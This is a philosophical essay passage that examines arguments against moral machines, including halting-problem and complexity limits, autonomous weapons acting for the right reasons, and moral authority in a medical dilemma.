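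Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies this result to machines that infer their moral principles from data. In his example, a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law has decided to strike enemy aircraft at a base. While it is on its way, a group of civilians gathers near the target. The drone must reconsider, but its program might go on calculating forever while the drone stays on course. It would then hit the base without having reached a new decision. Passamonti imagines a separate "Moral Checking Machine" that tries to determine in advance whether the drone will reach one. He argues that, by Turing's theorem, no such machine can be certain, so the drone cannot be a full moral agent.

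The theorem does not support that conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for all possible programs, but we can often prove that a particular program halts. Long division always halts, and so does a neural network that takes an image and returns "strike" or "abort" after a fixed number of multiplications. A chatbot can in principle keep adding words to its reply, but its operators can cap the length. Passamonti objects that nobody can understand what a learned model has inferred from its data. That may make the drone's answer hard to predict, but we can still prove that it will give one.

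Engineers could also add a timer that aborts the strike if the program reaches no decision within two seconds. Passamonti might reply that such an abort is not a moral decision, since the program has not finished weighing the civilians' lives. But the designers weighed those lives when they chose to make the drone turn back rather than carry on. The timer prevents endless calculation, though it does not guarantee a good decision.

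He contrasts the drone with a human operator, who he claims would always decide something, even if only to continue, but he gives no evidence for this. People freeze in emergencies, and an operator who is still thinking when the missile lands has not decided to continue either.

### A device that does harm if its program halts

The halting problem does yield a valid impossibility result about moral questions, but the proof needs a different example. Imagine a sealed device that runs a program p without outside input. The device releases poison gas into a crowded railway station if p ever halts, and otherwise does nothing. Assume that switching it on is permissible if and only if it will never do harm.

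Suppose that a procedure M could always determine whether switching on such a device is permissible. We could then settle whether any program p halts:

1. Describe a device of this kind that runs p.
2. Use M to determine whether switching it on is permissible.
3. If it is permissible, p never halts. If it is impermissible, p halts.

Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every p, so M cannot exist. (If p needs an input, we can write the input into its text.)

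This example requires no disagreement. Everyone can think it wrong to gas a railway station and can read the whole program. M fails because it cannot always work out a fact about the future, and the moral step would be trivial once that fact was known. Hume thought we should withhold judgment until we have all the facts. Here the case data determine the missing fact, but no general method can extract it.

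The result also covers an unlimited class of devices that may run forever, which hospitals, courts and cars never have to deal with. Suppose we ask only whether the device will release the gas within 100 years. If it performs a billion steps per second, a program can simulate about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ steps and see whether p halts. This may take a very long time, but it will finish. Limiting the device's memory also makes the question answerable. A device with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

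People have no known way around the limit either. Suppose p searches for an odd perfect number and halts when it finds one. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Mathematicians spent centuries trying to find an odd one, or prove that none exists, without success, so they could not have worked out whether the device was safe.

Most of us would refuse to switch on a device that might gas a station unless we had good evidence that it would not, so we could decide without knowing what it would actually do. A program could follow a similar rule by allowing a device only if it can be proved safe in at most 1,000 pages. There are finitely many possible proofs of that length in a fixed notation, so a program could in principle check them all. It would forbid some harmless devices, but it would always return an answer. The impossibility result therefore assumes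 that whether an act is permissible depends on what will actually happen, not on what anyone could reasonably know.

### When the best answer takes too long

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, distinguishes undecidable problems, which no procedure can solve in every case, from intractable ones, which a procedure can solve only with unrealistic computing resources. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For an input of 60 items, n² is 3,600, while 2ⁿ is more than a billion billion.

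Stenseke illustrates the difference with a salad bar. Rating each ingredient separately is quick, but the two tastiest ingredients may be disgusting together. To be sure of finding the best salad, you have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second.

An aid agency that must choose which villages to supply can face the same difficulty. Helping one village may draw in people from the next, and two deliveries may share a road that can carry only one lorry. The value of helping a village therefore depends on which others the agency helps. If these effects follow no simple pattern, a computer looking for the best plan has to check every combination:

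| Villages | Possible plans | Time at a billion plans per second |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 million billion | 13 days |
| 60 | 1.2 billion billion | 37 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

(For 60 ingredients at this speed, Stenseke gives 37 billion years, which appears to be a slip.)

He finds similar problems in several branches of ethics. An agent that judges by outcomes must predict the effects of combined actions in a world it can only partly observe. One that follows rules may have to work out whether its rules contradict each other, and one that learns from experience may need an unrealistic number of examples. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

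The word "perfect" matters because his results mostly concern how much computation it takes to guarantee the best answer in the hardest cases, and many real cases are easier. For example, when kidney exchanges limit cycles to three pairs, finding the largest possible number of transplants belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is always fast, but exchanges still solve it routinely. The aid agency could also use a quick method that usually finds a good plan, although it would not know how many more lives the best plan would have saved.

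No one can be morally perfect, for the same reason. If morality required the agency to find the best of 10³⁰ plans, its staff could do the right thing only by luck. Stenseke suggests that such limits should affect what we can reasonably expect of anyone who follows a moral theory. Agencies that stop searching at different points may choose different plans, but the search would take just as long even if everyone agreed on the value of every plan.

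### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second objection applies even if a machine gets around all of these obstacles and reaches the verdicts that a good person would reach. They argue that an autonomous weapon would still be morally objectionable because it could not act for the right reasons.

Purves and colleagues give the example of a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war in order to kill its members. He attacks only legitimate targets and obeys every rule of combat, yet most of us are disturbed by what he does. Another example is a sociopath who fights within the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations. Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons would be like sending large numbers of sociopaths to war as a matter of policy. They draw on a tradition, going back to Augustine, that says fighting justly requires the right intention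 as well as the right conduct.

Purves and colleagues argue that a machine cannot have such an intention, because acting for a reason requires certain attitudes. On some accounts, a person who acts for a reason has a belief and a desire that together explain the action. On others, the person must take some fact to count in favour of the action. Purves and colleagues deny that computers can have either kind of attitude.

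The racist soldier is a weak parallel, because he has a bad motive and a machine would have none. The sociopath is closer, but some of our unease about him may arise because we suspect he will break the rules when nobody is watching. Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that real soldiers do not always act for good reasons either. He prefers weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. He thinks a concern for reasons alone would favour human troops only if they were ideal.

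The number of mistakes also matters. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier with sound moral judgment who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 150 more attacks on the wrong target. It is hard to justify those attacks to the victims' families by pointing to the soldier's reasons.

Purves and colleagues accept that such benefits could outweigh their objection. They also accept that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary one, since only the first chooses whom to kill, though the smarter mine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians. These concessions make their position more reasonable, but they also mean that a machine's lack of reasons is only a moral objection to using it. It does not prove that the machine's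 decisions are wrong or that nobody could compute them.

Someone could also defend the machine by explaining its reasons in terms of its behavior. Suppose a weapon holds fire when a soldier surrenders and, all else equal, fires when he does not. In one sense, it held fire because he surrendered. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a useful military robot would sometimes make mistakes, so it would need to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A machine that responded properly to both surrender and blame would be sensitive to many of the considerations that move a good soldier. Purves and colleagues would reply that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature without caring whether anyone is cold. Studying a more complex system's verdicts will not settle whether it could care, because that is a question about minds.

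A later version of the objection concerns the person the machine kills. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that soldiers give up their protection from attack only to other human beings, because machines cannot understand the value of a life as humans can. This explains why a machine's lack of understanding might wrong even a soldier who was a legitimate target. But a gunner who fires a shell from 20 miles away also kills a soldier without having thought about him in particular, so the argument depends on how much the gunner's capacity to understand matters if he does not use it.

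### Moral authority and Adam's phone

The philosopher Robert Sparrow tests a similar idea with a medical case in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in reduced health. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack left no instructions, though as a philosopher he argued that people should do what is best for the greatest number. Adam loves him and does not know what to do.

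In Sparrow's example, Adam has to decide whether to let his father live. He installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, which reproduces the advice of an expert panel very accurately. He does what it recommends and sleeps well that night. Sparrow expects us to find this shallow. Nobody would object if Adam had used an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and if the figure turned out to be wrong, he could tell himself that he had relied on the best available advice. But if he later comes to think that he should have let his father live, he cannot excuse himself in that way, because his remorse will be about his own decision.

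Following the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that an arithmetic problem does not, and that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father may have something to teach Adam, while the same words printed on a tea towel would be banal. She can stand behind her advice because of the life she has led. A machine has no such life, and it lacks a face and body through which anyone could tell real remorse from pretence, so Sparrow thinks it makes no sense to call it wise or foolish.

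Sparrow's argument would be the same if every ethicist in the app's training data had given identical advice. He insists that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and he does not think two people in Adam's position could choose differently and be equally right.

Part of what is wrong with Adam's behaviour has nothing to do with machines, because he would be just as shallow if he rang a wise aunt and obeyed her without thinking. Sparrow agrees that nobody else can make the decision for Adam, so the example counts against delegating it to anyone. Sparrow's argument about authority applies more specifically to machines, but it matters less when Adam can check the advice for himself. If the app reminded him that Zack had twice said he would rather die than live as an invalid, the reminder would be worth considering whatever its source. Sparrow accepts that a machine, like a book, can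 help by offering a new way to see the problem.

Sparrow's account also suits family dilemmas better than public decisions. A judge's right to sentence a bank robber comes from her appointment and the law, not from having been poor or in prison. Similarly, a hospital's right to assign beds by a published rule comes from the way it adopted the rule. Sparrow would answer that the people who design or use a machine must still take responsibility for its decisions. That gives them a reason to be careful about where they use it, but doesn't prevent the machine from reaching the right decision.

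MacIntosh is much more hopeful about machines than these critics, but he partly agrees with them. He thinks a machine could take a full part in law and morality only if it set its own goals and cared about achieving them. Unlike Sparrow, he thinks engineers might eventually build such a machine.

Better prediction does not answer either objection, because both apply even when the predictions are accurate. The racist soldier and a conscientious one could attack exactly the same targets, so a program that predicted every attack would not reveal which of them was acting for the right reasons. Adam's app is already astonishingly accurate, but suppose it also predicted without fail what Adam himself would decide after a week of careful thought. He could then look up his decision without spending the week on it. He would know what he would have chosen, but he would not have done the thinking that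 led to that choice. If his aunt asked him why he had let Zack die, the only reason he could give her is that the app had predicted he would.
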